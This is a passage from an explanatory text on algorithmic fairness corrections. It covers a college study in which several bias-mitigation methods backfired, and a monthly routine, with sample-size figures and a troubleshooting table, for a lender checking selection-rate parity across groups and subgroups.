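Reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap from 16 points to 20 or more. Both implementations treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, but the smaller group here was the international students, who already had the higher rate. When McConvey and colleagues set the reject option method to favour the group with the lower rate, the gap narrowed to 8.6 points. With the same change, bias mitigation had no effect. The formula for t avoids this mistake because the sign of the measured disparity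 determines which group's cut-off goes down.

Of the six methods, the group-balanced one is closest to the parity rule and the only one that came near parity. It would have flagged about half of all students, far more than the 8–25% that the college's advisers could plausibly handle. Among international students who went on to succeed, the share with a correct prediction fell from 98% to 50%. The fixed rate of 50% caused much of this damage. In the loan example, a common rate of 50% adds 1.25 points of error instead of 0.8. Before the correction, 82% of the college's students had a positive prediction. Equal rates at that level would have flagged 18% of each group, but none of the methods did this.

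The remaining gap of 3.4 points is about seven standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the test sample. Every large group also ended below the target of 50%. Ties are a likely cause, because the researchers calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which can produce ties, and gave a positive prediction only to students above the cut-off. Everyone tied at the cut-off would then get a negative prediction.

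The bias-score method was not a fair test of Chen and colleagues' rule. It estimated each student's group from the predicted probability alone, while the original rule uses all the features, and it was not designed to achieve parity. It equalised the targeted success rates between men and women by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of unsuccessful women wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84%, so far fewer of them would have heard from an adviser. The researchers call this pattern "fairness theatre", in which the reported measure improves while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

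The study covers one college, and nobody could check the replica against the vendor's model. It is good evidence of how these corrections go wrong, but its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### A routine for checking the rule

The lender can measure selection rates every month because it doesn't need outcomes to do so. It should include every applicant except those whose data it used to fit the scores or choose the cut-offs. For each group, it records the number of applicants, the selection rate with a 95% interval, the average score, and the number of people scoring exactly at the cut-off. It also records the disparity with its sign, because an average of absolute gaps would not show an overcorrection. A group-blind lender needs a separate sample of people whose groups are known.

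With 1,000 applicants a month in the usual proportions, the monthly disparity has a 95% interval of about ±0.077. To have an 80% chance of detecting the disparity of −0.125 from the example above, the lender needs about 800 applicants, so one month is enough. Detecting the disparity of −0.041 takes about 7,200 applicants, or seven months of applications, so the lender should look at a running total as well as the latest month. Even with exact parity, the disparity will fall outside the interval by chance in one month out of 20, so the lender should check again after a single bad month before changing the cut-offs.

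Very small groups take longer to test. The college had 42 test students with no recorded gender or a non-binary one. Their positive rate was 45%, with an interval from 31% to 60%, which is too wide to tell whether they have parity with another group at 50%. The college should report that interval rather than merge the group into a larger one or declare that it passes.

Outcomes arrive later, and the lender can check them once or twice a year. For each group, it compares repayment with the predicted probability, especially near the cut-off, and calculates the share of repayers it rejected and the share of defaulters it approved. These checks require the small random sample of approvals below the cut-off. Ionescu and colleagues recommend comparing these error rates before and after a correction, which would have exposed the extra missed cases in their simulations. The lender should repeat all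 the checks whenever a supplier updates the model or the lender recalibrates its scores or starts serving a new region.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A gap from the first month, though the search found none | Chance in a small search sample, or a search on training cases | Search again on new people |
| One group's selection rate moves and the other's stays put | A change in that group's applicants or scores | Check that group's calibration, then search again |
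| A gap that jumps when a cut-off moves slightly | Tied scores | Count the people at the cut-off and use a lottery or a tolerance |
| A gap that grows month after month | Gradual change in the population | Search more often, and refit if calibration has slipped |
| No gap, but the group shares have changed | Cut-offs that are no longer the most accurate | Put the new shares into the formula and search again |
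| No gap, but repayment differs from the scores | Outdated or miscalibrated scores | Recalibrate within each group, then search again |
| No gap and good calibration, but doubts about the record | Biased outcomes | Check a sample of records against another source |

### Groups inside a group

Two groups can have equal selection rates even when people within one of them are treated unequally. For example, the lender approved 45% of the self-employed members of group 0 and 70% of its other members. Among 1,000 applicants, about 100 would belong to each of these subgroups. The 25-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so a lender that compared the subgroups would see the gap in one month of data.

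McConvey and colleagues corrected for age, gender and residency one at a time, so their study couldn't show what happened to groups such as older international women. A lender should check combinations of protected features where the groups are large enough, and also features such as occupation or region that might affect how well the model works.

If the lender checks 20 subgroups with 95% intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look unequal by luck. Requiring a gap of three standard errors reduces that chance to about 5%. A real gap in selection rates may reflect a difference in repayment, so the next step is to compare repayment with the scores inside the subgroup. The lender needs about 190 finished loans to self-employed borrowers to detect an error of 0.1 in their scores.
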